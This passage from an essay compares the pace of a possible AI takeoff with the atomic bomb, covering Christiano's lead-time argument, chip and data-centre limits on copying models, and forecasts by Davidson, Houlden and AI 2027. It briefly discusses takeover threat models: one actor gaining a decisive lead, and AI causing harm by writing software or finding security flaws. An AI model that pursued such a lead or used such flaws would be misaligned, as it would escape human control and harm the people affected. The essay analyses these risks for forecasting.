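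To apply Christiano's guess to AI, we need to adjust it for the pace of economic growth. He compared the four-year lead with an economy that doubled every 20 years, so the lead was a fifth of a doubling. A fifth of a doubling would be under ten months if world output doubled every four years, and about ten weeks if it doubled every year. GPT-4 ranked first among AI models for 50 weeks, so a similar lead during even a "slow" takeoff would exceed the ten months. This comparison assumes that AI matters in a conflict as much as nuclear weapons do.

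### Copies and factories

A commenter in the same discussion points out that atomic bombs took years to reach mass production, whereas a company can copy an AI model in minutes once it is trained. This difference could make AI more abrupt than the bomb was, and the commenter concludes that nuclear weapons are a poor analogy for the risk from AI. Christiano had similarly noted that information technology can change much faster than manufacturing.

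But a copy needs a chip to run on. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. The American stockpile of atomic bombs grew about 2.8-fold a year between 1947 and 1950. Making chips or bombs takes large factories, and data centres also need electricity. Epoch estimates that the computers in the largest data centre use 946 megawatts, about the output of a big nuclear reactor.

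The main difference between the atomic bomb and AI is how much of the necessary material or hardware already exists when a breakthrough arrives. In 1945 the United States had to make the uranium and plutonium for each new bomb, whereas the data centres that ran an old AI model can switch to a better one almost as soon as it appears.

The number of copies a company can run at that point depends on how much computing power each one needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has enough chips for a million copies of its old system, and that each copy of the new one needs 20 times as much computing power. It could run 50,000 copies at first. If its computing power grew 4.6-fold a year, it would reach a million in just under two years, or sooner if engineers made the model more efficient in the meantime, as they usually do. That delay is much shorter than the bomb's, but long enough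 that a system needing so much computing power wouldn't transform the economy immediately.

Because AI models are easy to copy, leads in AI may also be shorter. Soviet spies obtained many of the bomb's secrets, according to one commenter, but the Soviet Union still took four years to catch up because it had to build its own plants. Someone who stole a finished AI model could use it as soon as they had the chips. Easy copying therefore makes it easier for one new system to have sudden effects, but harder for its owner to keep the benefits to itself.

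The need for physical construction also limits the speed of an AI takeoff. One commenter said AIs would still have to move atoms before anything really bad happened, and someone replied that they could do a lot of harm just by moving electrons. Each is right about a different measure. An AI can write software or find security flaws without a factory, but AI would need years of construction to double the output of steel or housing.

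### What the recent forecasts predict

Recursive self-improvement is no longer a specialist topic. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that few ideas excite AI experts as much. Recent forecasts mostly concern AI's ability and the pace of research, and focus less on world output than Christiano's definition did.

In an earlier report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. This definition leaves out the delay before anyone puts the AI to work. He estimated a 50% chance that takeoff would take less than three years and a 10% chance that it would take less than three months.

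Davidson and Houlden start at a later point, when AI can do all of an AI company's research. They imagine replacing every researcher with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much thinking. Progress speeds up by much less, since extra researchers duplicate each other's work and experiments still need chips. They estimate a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and a 20% chance that ten years would. By the standard AI Impacts used for the atomic bomb, ten years of progress in one is nine years ahead of the trend, just short of a substantial discontinuity.

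| Forecast | Measure | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | doubling time of world output | a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling |
| Open Philanthropy | share of cognitive tasks AI could do | from 20% to 100% in under three years, at even odds |
| AI 2027, 2025 | ability, and speed of AI research | past human level in mid-2027, superintelligence by early 2028 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | years of AI progress in one year | more than three, with 60% probability |
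| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | dates of ability milestones | full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than in its previous model |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the forecast as gradually improving agents in 2025 and 2026, followed in 2027 by coding agents good enough to cause an intelligence explosion. The gradual improvement has happened. The rest of the forecast depends on how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of it. The forecasters now expect less of this early speedup, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives that as a large part of the reason for its later dates.

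None of these forecasts gives a date for when one country or company could overpower the others. That would require predicting leads, stockpiles of chips and the willingness to use them, and the history of 1945 to 1949 suggests that willingness is the hardest to predict. Measures of ability are easier to check, because researchers can test soon after a system's release whether it automates coding, whereas economists can recognise a year in which world output doubled only after it is over.
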